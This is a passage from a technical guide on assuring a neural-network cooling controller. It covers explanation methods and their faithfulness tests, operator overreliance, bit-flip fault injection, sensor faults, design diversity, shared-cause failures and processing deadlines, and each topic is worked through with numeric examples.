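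A decision tree is another readable model. It is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the temperature above 375 °C?", and each path through them ends in a command. Adelard accepts that trees are naturally easier to explain than most AI, but a tree can grow too large to be readable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a computer can always list the rules behind a deep tree's command, even though no person could work through the tree unaided.

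### Importance scores

An importance score measures how much one input contributed to the output. For an image, the scores form a heat map called a saliency map. Three common scoring methods are easiest to compare if we treat the formula above as a network. Suppose the vessel is at 379 °C and heating at 2 °C per second. The formula gives 140, so the valve opens to its limit of 100%.

- **Gradient:** Change each input very slightly and measure the effect. The valve stays at 100% either way, so both scores are zero.
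- **Integrated gradients:** Choose a baseline, here a steady 370 °C, at which the valve is 20% open. Move both inputs gradually from the baseline to their real values and add up the effect of each. The valve reaches 100% two-thirds of the way along, so temperature scores two-thirds of 90 and heating rate two-thirds of 30.
- **Shapley values:** Switch the inputs from the baseline to their real values one at a time, in every possible order, and average the effects. Temperature adds 80 points if it goes first and 50 if it goes second. Heating rate adds 30 or nothing. The popular SHAP method approximates these values.

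| Method | Temperature | Heating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 60 | 20 |
| Shapley values | 65 | 15 |

All three calculations are correct, but they measure slightly different things. The baseline also matters, since starting from 368 °C would raise temperature's integrated-gradients score from 60 to about 79. An assessor who receives a list of scores therefore needs to know the method and the baseline. The scores don't show whether 100% was the right command.

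A controller's decisions are also hard to explain because its inputs form a time series in which earlier readings influence later ones. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that a flat list of scores cannot give a faithful global explanation of a time-series model. There is also little experience of using explanation methods on industrial plant. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most experiments with saliency maps for learned controllers used Atari video games.

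### A simple model that imitates the network

If the network is too complicated to read, the developer can train a readable model to copy it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER that does this with decision trees:

1. Let the network control the system, and record each state together with the network's command.
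2. Give more weight to the states in which a wrong command would be most costly.
3. Train a decision tree on the weighted records.
4. Let the tree control the system, look up what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches, and add these examples to the records.
5. Repeat from step 2 several times and keep the best tree.

Step 4 is needed because the tree's mistakes lead to states that the network would never have reached. The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes (a node is a question or a final command) and matched the networks' performance on a simplified version of Pong and on balancing a pole.

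Developers usually judge such a copy by its fidelity, the share of decisions on which it matches the network. The cooling network's commands vary continuously, so a developer might count a match when both commands fall within the same 5-point band. Suppose a tree matches the network on 99% of decisions. At ten decisions a second, the network makes 864,000 decisions a day, and the tree differs on 8,640 of them.

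Whether that matters depends on where the differences fall. If the vessel spends 20 seconds a day above 375 °C, only 200 decisions a day come from that range. Two trees could then have the same fidelity and very different value:

| | Decisions a day | Tree A differs | Tree B differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 375 °C and below | 863,800 | 8,640 | 8,440 |
| Above 375 °C | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Fidelity | | 99% | 99% |

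Tree A matches every decision the network makes near the trip setting, while Tree B is wrong about all of them. An assessor who read Tree B might find a rule that opens the valve fully at 376 °C and approve a network that leaves it half closed. Even a tree with a fidelity of 99.97% could make all 200 errors. It also matters whether the differences occur in a row, since one wrong command does little harm but 20 in a row could set off the trip.

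Bastani and colleagues prove the same point with a small artificial problem. A copy that differs from the original on only a tiny share of steps earns no reward, because it chooses wrongly at the one place where the choice matters. Another copy earns almost the full reward despite differing on a large share of steps. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Atari games. A copy with 82.9% fidelity played one game badly, while a copy of a different network, with 54.7% fidelity, outplayed its original at another.

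In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained decision trees to copy networks that steer simulated drones around a grid. The trees had 97.9% fidelity. About 68% of the differences between the trees and the networks arose in crowded areas, and only 7% arose close to another drone. The 7% is not reassuring by itself, because if the drones were that close in only 1% of decisions, the trees would differ from the networks there seven times as often as on average. Running the networks themselves for 10,000 episodes provided better evidence. It gave a collision probability of 0.2%, compared with 0.3% calculated from the trees. The gap was wider for the probability of capturing every target, which was 48.2% for the networks and 43.8% for the trees.

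A guarantee based on fidelity alone is much weaker. Farooq and Iqbal show that:

network's probability of failure ≤ tree's probability of failure + number of steps × share of differences

If the tree and the network differ on 2.1% of 200 steps, the second term is 4.2. No probability can exceed 1, so the formula gives no useful bound. A ten-minute episode of the cooling network has 6,000 steps, so 99% fidelity makes the term 6,000 × 0.01 = 60. For the term to be as low as 0.01, the tree could differ from the network on only about 1.4 decisions a day.

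Raising fidelity also makes a tree harder to read. Farooq and Iqbal's trees had about 1,800 questions each. Limiting each path to ten questions cut fidelity to 91.2%, while a limit of 20 raised it to 98.3% but required about 4,200 questions in total. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors read only the branches that lead to likely collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes. Ringer and Tokic (2026) also say that extracted trees are often too large to understand reliably, and they study ways to prune them after extraction in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*.

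The developer can avoid the fidelity problem by replacing the network with the tree. The explanation is then exact, and any differences from the network affect only performance. If the tree controls the vessel as well as the network did, the ALARP comparison favours the tree.

### Formal explanations

A formal explanation is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the output, however the other inputs vary within stated ranges. No input can be removed from the set without losing that guarantee. *Slice and Explain* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A program starts with every input fixed at its actual value, then frees the inputs one at a time. After freeing each one, it uses a logical solver to search for permitted values of the free inputs that would change the output. If there are none, the input stays free. Otherwise, the program fixes it again.

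At 379 °C and a heating rate of 2 °C per second, the formula commands the valve to open fully. Suppose the permitted heating rates run from 0 to 5 °C per second. If the temperature stays at 379 °C, the lowest possible result over that range is 110, so the valve stays fully open. If the temperature can vary too, the valve could close. The temperature alone is therefore a sufficient explanation of the command, and a faulty heating-rate reading within that range could not have changed it.

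The explanation depends on the stated range of inputs. If the vessel could also be cooling at 1 °C per second, the lowest result would be 95%, and the explanation would have to include both inputs. One command can have several formal explanations. If the controller used the higher of two thermometer readings and both were 379 °C, either reading alone would be a sufficient explanation.

These explanations are provably correct, but they take a great deal of computation for large networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the computation by explaining a simplified version of the network and then refining it, and every explanation produced along the way also holds for the original. *FAME* (2026) uses approximation to explain an image network for which exact methods are impractical. A cooling network with a few sensor inputs would be much easier to explain. The proof still applies only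 to the readings that the developer asked about, and a whole range of conditions needs a different proof.

### How researchers test explanations

Unlike formal explanations, scores don't come with a proof, so they need testing. The best-known tests are in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The researchers reasoned that if a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random values, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checked how the maps changed. In a second experiment, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

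Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no learning. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result, with maps that looked much the same to the eye even though the pattern of positive and negative scores had broken down. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that judging maps by eye can mislead.

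*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified these findings by showing that the results depend on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed on tasks designed so that the relevant object was known. Researchers still use the weight test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). It is best treated as a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong. The vessel's developer could run it in an afternoon. If temperature ranked as the most important input even for a network with random weights, the developer could learn nothing about training from the score.

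A more direct test is to change the input and see whether the network responds as the explanation predicts. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) describes how Atrey, Clary and Jensen did this in 2020 with game-playing networks, for instance by mirroring the wall of bricks in Breakout. Popular explanations based on saliency maps often failed this test. According to Maier and colleagues, the basic problem is that nobody knows the true mechanism behind a deep network's decision, so there is nothing to check an explanation against. They rebuilt the Atari console as a test object whose workings are fully known, but have so far run only a small trial of explanation methods on it.

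Two widely used tests of an explanation remove inputs, usually by resetting them to a baseline. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when the inputs identified as important are removed, and a large change is good. Sufficiency measures how much it changes when only those inputs are kept, and a small change is good. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

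This can easily happen in the vessel. Suppose the formula uses the higher of two thermometer readings, both are 375 °C, and the heating rate is 2 °C per second, so the valve is exactly 100% open. The baseline is again a steady 370 °C. The important input is thermometer 1 according to one explanation and the heating rate according to another.

| Explanation | Change when removed (higher is better) | Change when only it is kept (lower is better) |
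|---|---|---|
| Thermometer 1 | 0 points | 30 points |
| Heating rate | 30 points | 50 points |

The heating rate scores higher on comprehensiveness, the removal test, because thermometer 2 makes up for the loss of thermometer 1. Thermometer 1 scores higher on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the explanation has to justify the choice of test. An investigator who wants to know whether a failed thermometer caused a command needs the removal test. A developer should choose the test before seeing the results, to avoid picking one that suits the explanation.

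In recent tests, some scores matched the model's behavior much better than others. *GRAIL* (2026) tested scores on time series, including heart recordings, by replacing sections with realistic data. For its best methods, the correlation between the scores and the model's real responses ranged from 0.66 to 0.92 across six data sets. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that SHAP scores inside language models had a correlation of only about 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of an effect, and almost none with its direction. A cooling network is a very different model, but a similar result there would be serious, because an assessor needs to know whether low coolant pressure makes the network open the valve or close it.

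Averages can also hide failures in individual cases. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) found that its attribution method scored clearly better than random on average over 30 sales records, but that scores varied widely between records. Such a result supports using the method to look for general patterns, but only weakly supports using it to explain a single command in an investigation.

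### What explanations do to operators' decisions

Even a faithful explanation may not stop operators from relying too heavily on an AI. *WebXAII* (2025) describes five studies in which Vasconcelos and colleagues measured this overreliance by having people find the right exit from a maze with an AI's help. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites two studies whose titles suggest that explanations help only in some cases. According to one title, explanations can reduce overreliance. According to the other, from 2024, explanations based on input features did so for easy decisions but not for hard ones, and people can verify an answer only when they know it.

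An operator can check whether coolant pressure is low by reading a gauge, but cannot check whether pressure contributed 12 points to the controller's command.

Overreliance also occurs in practice. The MHRA's pilot reviewed 180 reports at two hospital sites and found a pattern of overreliance at one, where fatigue, time pressure, distraction and experience all contributed. The pilot did not single out explanations as the cause, but the MHRA warns that current standards do not fully cover overreliance that explanations encourage.

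The vessel's owner can use drills to measure how explanations affect operators' decisions. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) recorded operators' decisions before and after they used an explanation interface, which makes it possible to count how often people abandon a correct judgement for wrong advice. Suppose operators correctly reject 40 faulty commands, then change their minds about ten of them after reading the explanations. The explanations have made those ten decisions worse, even if the operators say the explanations were helpful.

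### The dispute over building explanation in

Adelard says that giving operators reasons for a controller's decisions is appropriate only if the reasons are correct and understandable, and that this is "not true" of current explainable AI. It doubts that better methods will fully solve the problem, because a network's behaviour comes from data and the network has no rich model of the plant on which to base a meaningful reason. Adelard still supports more research, and wants operators to be able to investigate for themselves.

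SAFEXPLAIN, a European research project on cars, trains and spacecraft, starts from the opposite end. CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI*, which covers the project's work up to March 2024, argues that machine learning in safety-critical systems must follow the same development principles as other software. The project therefore adapts the safety process, the software architecture and the computing platform together, including its timing. Its software supplies information with each prediction about whether to trust it, based on three checks:

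- whether the input differs from the training data
- whether the model can be trusted on this input even if it resembles the training data
- whether the input contains enough information, which it may not if objects overlap.

By March 2024, outside specialists had assessed the project's safety lifecycle favourably, but the case studies were still in preparation.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Adelard doubts explanations of why a network gave an output, while SAFEXPLAIN's checks determine whether to use that output. Those checks are monitors, so they need the same tests as the monitors in the runway experiment.

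*xSRL* (2024) goes further and presents safety as a product of explainability. However, when an attacker interfered with one of its learned controllers, the explanations matched the controller's actions only 42.8% of the time. Operators need explanations mainly under abnormal conditions, so explanations that fail then are of little use. Bloomfield and Rushby's middle position is more defensible. They list explanations, diversity and layered defences among the ways to reduce the trust placed in learned perception.

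For now, Adelard has the stronger case about operators. Its objection is much weaker for developers and investigators, who have time to check an explanation before acting on it.

### Claims an explanation can support

| Claim in the safety case | Can an explanation support it? |
|---|---|
| The network relied on a faulty input in this event | Yes, if replaying the event with a corrected input changes the command |
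| These readings guarantee a fully open valve | Yes, if the explanation is formal and the stated ranges are right |
| The controller opens the valve in time throughout the operating domain | Only if the readable model is itself the controller |
| The network uses its inputs sensibly in general | Weakly, and only with faithfulness tests in the conditions that matter |
| The network loses control at most once a year | No, because an explanation contains no failure rate |
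| The network has no hidden faults | No, because the explained cases may not include them |
| Operators will notice the network's mistakes | No, this needs drills |

Explanations are better at revealing faults than at ruling them out. If an explanation's scores suggest that the network ignores coolant pressure, the developer can lower the pressure in simulation and see whether the valve command changes. A fault confirmed this way is solid evidence even if the scores that led to it were unreliable. If the scores suggest no fault, the developer has learned little, because the scores may be wrong.

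Investigators can test a frozen network in the same way by replaying the event. They need a record of every input, the exact version of the network and any internal values carried over from earlier cycles. Bloomfield and Rushby note that logging may itself be a critical function for this reason. If the log for 03:12 contains only the thermometer reading and the valve command, no explanation method can recover the pressure reading that might have caused the error.

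## Fault tolerance: hardware, sensors and shared weaknesses

The evidence so far assumes that the cooling network's computer runs the weights the developer tested, and that its sensors report the true conditions. Either assumption can fail in service, so the developer has to find out what the network would then command, how often such a failure is likely to happen, and whether the same fault would also disable the trip.

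### From fault to command

A bit flip changes a stored 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0. Cosmic radiation, electrical noise and low supply voltage can all cause one. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) separates flips in the learned weights from flips in temporary results, such as a layer's output. In the cooling network, a flip in a temporary result usually spoils only one command, because the network recalculates that result in the next cycle. A flip in a weight can distort every command until someone reloads the weights.

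Conventional control computers have the same problem. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down in cruise for 4 to 5 seconds, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, citing the US investigators' preliminary findings, reports that the aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries. Airbus then warned that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt flight-control data. Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, put the number of jets that might be affected at about 6,000. The cause is uncertain, and EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026) calls a flight-computer malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". According to BEA, the aircraft was probably switching between flight computers at the time, which is a good reason to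 test the changeover as well as the backup.

In a sensor fault, the computer works correctly but its data are false. If the vessel's thermometer sticks at 370 °C, the network receives a steady reading and leaves the valve partly open. At the worst heating rate, the real temperature reaches 400 °C in 6 seconds. A range check would not detect the fault, since 370 °C is the normal reading.

Drift is a slower fault. If the thermometer reads a further 0.1 °C low each week, the network runs the vessel hotter and hotter while appearing to hold it at 370 °C. After 70 weeks, a trip that used the same thermometer would act at a true temperature of 387 °C, the latest safe point. Any further drift would leave the vessel unprotected against the fastest heating.

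A learned weakness can cause a failure even when no component is broken. If a network learned to open a worn valve too late because of a gap in the plant records, every copy of that network will open it too late.

### Why the position of the bit matters

Computers often store a network's numbers in a kind of scientific notation. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two) and 23 for the fraction (the remaining digits). For example, the computer stores 10 as 1.25 × 2³.

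The one-weight controller described earlier sets the valve opening (%) to *w* × (temperature − 368), with *w* = 10, and limits the result to between 0 and 100%. The vessel is at 376 °C.

| Flipped bit | Weight becomes | Valve command |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 80% |
| Last bit of the fraction | 10.000001 | 80% |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 20 | 100% |
| Second-lowest bit of the exponent | 2.5 | 20% |
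| Highest bit of the exponent | about 3 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0% |
| Sign | −10 | 0% |

Flipping the last bit changes the weight by about one part in ten million. Flipping the highest exponent bit makes the weight practically zero, so the valve stays closed at any temperature. The same flip would turn a weight of 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, so the harm depends on the stored value as well as on which bit flips.

The number format can also limit the damage from a bit flip. An 8-bit integer has no exponent and only 256 possible values, so a flip cannot produce an extremely large weight. However, the running totals in the calculation need more bits, and a flip in one of them can still cause a large error.

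### Designing a fault-injection campaign

In a fault-injection campaign, the developer deliberately causes faults and counts the results. The developer first chooses a fault model, which defines which faults to inject, where, and how many at a time. Most campaigns flip one bit per run. *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (2024) justifies this with an estimate of 2.82 × 10⁻⁷ upsets a day for each flip-flop (a one-bit storage circuit) in a satellite in geostationary orbit. At that rate, a chip with 100,000 flip-flops would have one upset about every 35 days, so two during a single calculation are extremely unlikely. The argument is weaker for weights, which may stay in memory for months while flips accumulate.

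Sampling is necessary because even a small network has too many possible faults to try them all. For a simple random sample:

number of injections ≈ *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

Here *p* is the expected share of harmful faults, *e* is the margin of error, and *z* is 2.58 for 99% confidence. A developer who does not know *p* can use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. A margin of 1 percentage point then requires about 16,600 injections. *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (2024) compared sample sizes on a network with 1.9 million possible faults in one type of memory. A sample of about 16,000 injections, sized for a 1% margin, gave results consistent with those from 194,000 injections, but a sample sized for a 5% margin was unreliable. About 93.6% of the faults never reached the output.

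A better sample can be much smaller. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, sort the stored values into groups in which a given flip causes a similar numerical change. They inject more faults into groups that are common or hard to predict, and then weight each group's result by how often its values occur:

overall harmful share = Σ (group's share of values × group's harmful share)

If 90% of values are in a group where 0.1% of flips do harm, and 10% are in a group where 40% do, the overall share of harmful flips is 4.1% when weighted by group size, whereas a plain average of the two groups would give 20%. On a small image network, Bires and colleagues needed 34,934 fault injections, which took 28 minutes, to reach 99% confidence with a 1% margin of error. An older sampling method needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours. They also tested all 9.4 million possible faults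 on the network's intermediate values, and their estimates matched the true rates to within the margin. They counted any change in the predicted label as a failure, and they leave open whether single flips represent real hardware faults.

A controller needs outcome classes that reflect the effect on the plant:

| Outcome | Meaning for the cooling network |
|---|---|
| No effect | The command does not change |
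| Tolerable error | The command changes, but the temperature stays below 380 °C |
| Detected fault | A check rejects the command and the conventional controller takes over |
| Silent failure | No check notices the wrong command, and the trip has to act |
| Hang | New commands stop arriving |

The last two classes need different protection. A timer can catch a hang but not a wrong command that arrives on time. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) ran 100,000 fault injections in each scenario and found that visible faults in the control circuit of an unprotected AI chip mostly produced incorrect results and rarely caused hangs.

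If 0.4% of injections cause silent failures and the confidence interval has a margin of 1 percentage point, the true share could be as high as 1.4%. The interval accounts only for the uncertainty from sampling faults. If every injection takes place at a steady 370 °C, even a million of them provide no evidence about rapid heating.

### Campaigns on controllers

Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, injected 5,000 single-bit flips into each of two networks that steer cars. They counted a flip as a failure if it changed the steering angle by more than a threshold, which they set at four values from 15 to 120 degrees. Averaged over the four thresholds, 24.98% of flips caused a failure in one network and 20.42% in the other. One flip changed the steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°. The rates come from only ten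 input images per network, and the experiment did not test whether the car would have recovered on the next image.

In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in the weights of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system in commercial use, and let the car respond in a driving simulator. They compared flips in random weights with flips in bits chosen by searching for the largest effect on the car's path. They also compared random timing with flips at dangerous moments, such as when the car was close to the one in front.

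| Flipped bits | Timing | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% | 1% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% |
| Random | Dangerous moment | 0.5% | 1% |
| Searched | Random | 31% | 68% |
| Searched | Dangerous moment | 42.25% | 76% |

The searched flips were mostly in exponent and sign bits, while the random ones were all in sign bits, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of choosing the right weights. The 42.25% is more relevant to an attacker who can choose which bits to flip. It is not a failure rate for cars on the road, because OpenPilot has more than 53 billion possible double flips and radiation does not select the most harmful ones. The search also identifies the weights that most need protection.

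A third campaign tested a learned controller that makes a new decision at every step. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) injected errors into a Minecraft-playing agent that uses a language model to plan the work and a smaller network to control each movement. The planner's success rate collapsed when about two bits in 100 million were wrong, while the controller's did not collapse until about one in 10,000 were. Xie and colleagues explain that the controller can correct a bad movement at the next step, whereas one bad plan misdirects hundreds of steps. The controller was still vulnerable at critical moments. Errors did little harm while it searched for a tree, but could ruin the precise sequence of strokes needed to cut one down.

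The cooling network also corrects itself every 100 milliseconds, so it should tolerate occasional errors in temporary results. Its developer should still inject faults while the simulated vessel is at 378 °C and heating quickly, when the network has the least time to recover. Each Minecraft result came from about 100 runs, which is enough to reveal a collapse in performance but not a rare failure.

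To use injection results in the safety case, the developer multiplies the share of flips that cause harm by the rate of flips. If the vessel's computer had one uncorrected flip in ten years and 5% of flips made the network lose control, flips would cause 0.005 losses of control a year. That is a small part of the allowance of one loss a year, provided that the trip runs on separate hardware.

### Protecting the network from flipped bits

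**Error-correcting memory** stores extra check bits with each word of data. The usual kind can correct one flipped bit per word but only detect two, which is why Zhao and colleagues chose double flips. However, the memory corrects both flips if they are in different words. If they are in the same word, it reports an error, and the computer can stop the network. The cooling vessel could then switch to its conventional controller while the computer reloads the weights from a protected copy. Because the model is frozen, the computer can also regularly compare the weights with a stored checksum.

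**Limits on internal values** catch the largest errors wherever they arise. Chen and colleagues recorded the range of values inside each network on its training data, then cut any larger value back to the limit. Failures fell from 24.98% to 0.49% in one steering network but only from 20.42% to 7.35% in the other, whose final calculation magnified small errors. In the example above, the limits brought the steering angle back to 156.91°. The limits added about 0.5% to the computation and did not reduce accuracy on normal data.

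Xie and colleagues instead set any out-of-range value to zero, which raised the controller's success rate by up to 73 percentage points at a high error rate. The vessel's designer should be careful with this method, because a zero in the wrong place could close the valve. Limits derived from ordinary data might also suppress a correct but unusually strong response to an emergency. They also miss errors that stay in range, such as a weight that falls from 10 to 2.5.

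**Duplicated computation** means running the network twice and comparing the commands. It can detect small errors as well as large ones, but Xie and colleagues estimate that it at least doubles the computation, and the second result must still arrive before the deadline. Each run needs its own copy of the weights, because two runs that read the same corrupted weight will produce the same wrong command. With three copies, a voter can identify the faulty one and continue, whereas two copies can show only that something is wrong. For voting and similar mechanisms, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend well-proven products over "homespun" solutions.

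### Comparing sensors

A second thermometer can reveal a fault that a range check misses. If each thermometer is accurate to within 1 °C, two healthy ones can differ by up to 2 °C, so the designer might use an alarm that triggers at a difference of 3 °C and opens the valve fully.

In a bad case, the first thermometer sticks at 379 °C, just below the trip setting, as the vessel begins to heat at 5 °C per second. The alarm sounds when the second thermometer reads 382 °C. With a reaction time of 2.6 seconds, the temperature peaks at 395 °C, or 396 °C if the second thermometer reads 1 °C low. If the thermometers agreed at the start, the same alarm detects a drift of 0.1 °C per week after about 30 weeks, well before the 70 weeks it would take to use up the trip's margin.

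When two thermometers disagree, their readings alone don't show which one is wrong. The system can be designed to act on the higher reading, which is safe but causes an unnecessary shutdown when a thermometer reads too high. With three thermometers, the system can use the middle reading and keep running after one fails high or low. Both arrangements assume that the thermometers fail independently. If a technician calibrates them against the same faulty reference, they will all give the same wrong reading.

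As well as bit flips, the developer should inject sensor faults into the simulation, including stuck readings, slow drift, noise and delayed data. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, suggests using sensor reliability to set the conditions for testing a network. If maintenance records show that thermometers typically drift by 2 °C between calibrations, the tests should include errors of at least that size.

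### Identical copies and different networks

Identical copies work well against random faults because a bit flip in one computer does not cause one in another. If each computer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a random fault during an episode, both fail together about once in 100 million episodes. But a learned weakness that appears in 1 in 10,000 episodes makes both copies fail in the same episodes, so the second copy does not reduce the failure rate. Comparing the two computers' commands also raises no alarm, because the commands match. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that backup power-grid systems failed in the same way as the primary ones in the 2003 North American blackout.

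Using different networks can reduce shared weaknesses. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) suggests training them on different data or from different starting weights, or combining a network with a decision tree and a rule-based system. A voter then chooses among the outputs. The more often the combined systems fail on the same inputs, the smaller the benefit.

*Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) explains the problem with a model by Littlewood and Miller. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the probability that a randomly chosen product of a development method fails on *x*. If two teams work separately with methods A and B:

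probability that both fail = average θ_A × average θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are difficult for both methods. For example, if 1% of heating episodes are hard and a network trained by either team fails on half of them, each network fails in 0.5% of all episodes. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 0.0025% of episodes. Instead, both fail in a quarter of the hard episodes, or 0.25% of all episodes, which is 100 times as often. If no episode were hard for both methods, the networks would never fail together.

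Experiments show that separate training alone may not achieve much. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) trained two image networks of the same design on separate halves of the data. The networks scored 99.42% and 99.56% individually and 99.57% in combination. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.003% of images, but the combination was wrong on 0.43%. (The combination could also be wrong when only one network was, so 0.43% is not an exact measure of shared failures.) A single network of the same design scored 99.58% when trained on all the data, so splitting the data between two networks did not improve accuracy.

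A larger recent experiment used ordinary programs written by AI, not neural networks. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 versions of one program on a million inputs. A single version failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. If the versions had failed independently, a vote of three would have failed less than once. Voting still helped, and 11,844 of the voting groups had no failures. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. If two networks are trained on the same plant records, any gaps in those records will likewise affect both.

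*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) limits its conclusions to the models and data it tested, so the vessel's developer should measure shared failures directly. If one network fails in 50 of 10,000 test episodes and another fails in 40, independent failures would coincide in about 0.2 episodes on average. If both networks fail in the same episode 15 times, the developer cannot multiply their failure rates to estimate how often they fail together.

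Voting is also harder with valve positions than with labels. If three networks command 20%, 22% and 100%, choosing the middle value is right if the third network is faulty, but dangerous if the first two share a weakness. If the voter chose the widest opening instead, a single faulty network could flood the vessel. The conventional trip is a better source of diversity because it isn't trained on the plant records.

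### When one fault defeats both protections

The trip's different method does not help if it uses the same thermometer as the network. The earlier calculation assumed that the network loses control once a year and that the trip fails on one demand in 1,000, which just meets the owner's target of 0.001 damaging events a year. Suppose that 2% of the losses of control come from a fault in a shared thermometer, which also blinds the trip. The trip works normally in the other 98%:

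rate of damage = 1 × (0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 1)
= 0.00098 + 0.02
≈ 0.021 a year

Damage now occurs about once in 48 years, roughly 21 times as often as the owner tolerates. The shared fault accounts for 95% of that rate. If the designer made the rest of the trip ten times as reliable, the rate would fall only from 0.0210 to 0.0201 a year. Valiaveedu makes the same point more generally by treating AI as a dependent failure mode, where the usual assumption is independence.

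The designer could add a second thermometer and have the system open the valve when the two readings differ. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous faults that such a check catches. A fault counts as caught only if the valve can still open in time.

| Sensor faults caught in time | Damage per year if the trip fails on 1 demand in 1,000 | Damage per year if it fails on 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
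| None | 0.0210 | 0.0205 |
| 95% | 0.0020 | 0.0015 |
| 99% | 0.0012 | 0.0007 |

Only the last combination meets the target. The original trip uses the whole allowance before shared faults are counted, so even 99% coverage is not enough without a more reliable trip.

Giving the trip its own thermometer is simpler, but it does not reduce the shared fraction to zero. The two thermometers may share a power supply, a cable route, a manufacturing defect or a calibration error. The network and the trip may also share a processor. Bloomfield and Rushby describe architecture as a way to create fault containment regions, which limit how far a fault can spread. For the vessel, this means separate sensors, computers and power supplies, as well as the separate valves that the earlier calculation required.

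The 2% figure is difficult to support with operating data. At 0.02 events a year, one vessel would have such a fault about once in 50 years, so a few years without one would be almost no evidence for the estimate. The developer has to combine failure records from many similar thermometers with an analysis of everything the two protections share. The developer should also check whether the target still holds if the estimate is several times too low.

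### Evidence to file

| Evidence | What to record for the cooling vessel | What a reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Failure analysis | Each way that a sensor, memory, processor, power supply or valve can fail, and the command that results | Whether it includes readings that are wrong but plausible |
| Injection results | Fault model, sampling method, vessel conditions, count in each outcome class and confidence intervals | Whether the team injected faults during rapid heating |
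| Diagnostic coverage | The share of dangerous faults that each check catches, and how long it takes | Whether the valve can still open in time after detection |
| Analysis of shared causes | Parts, suppliers, training data and maintenance tasks that the protections have in common, with the estimated shared fraction | What supports the estimate, and how sensitive the damage rate is to it |

Retraining changes the stored weights, so the same bit flip may have a different effect in the new version. The developer therefore has to repeat the fault-injection campaign on the retrained network and measure again how often that network fails together with any other network in the vote.

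## Processing speed and deadlines

A command can be correct and still fail to protect the vessel if it arrives too late. Four terms describe the timing of a control system:

- **Deadline:** the latest time at which a result is still useful.
- **Latency:** the time between an input and the command that depends on it.
- **Jitter:** the variation in latency from one cycle to the next.
- **Worst-case execution time:** the longest time a computation can take on given hardware. Time spent waiting for other programs comes on top of this.

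### Why an average is not enough

Suppose the cooling network takes 20 milliseconds in 9,999 cycles out of 10,000 and 2 seconds in the other one. At 864,000 cycles a day, it would stall about 86 times a day, even though its average time of 20.2 milliseconds is well within the 100-millisecond cycle. At the worst heating rate, one stall is long enough for the vessel to warm from 370 °C to the trip setting of 380 °C.

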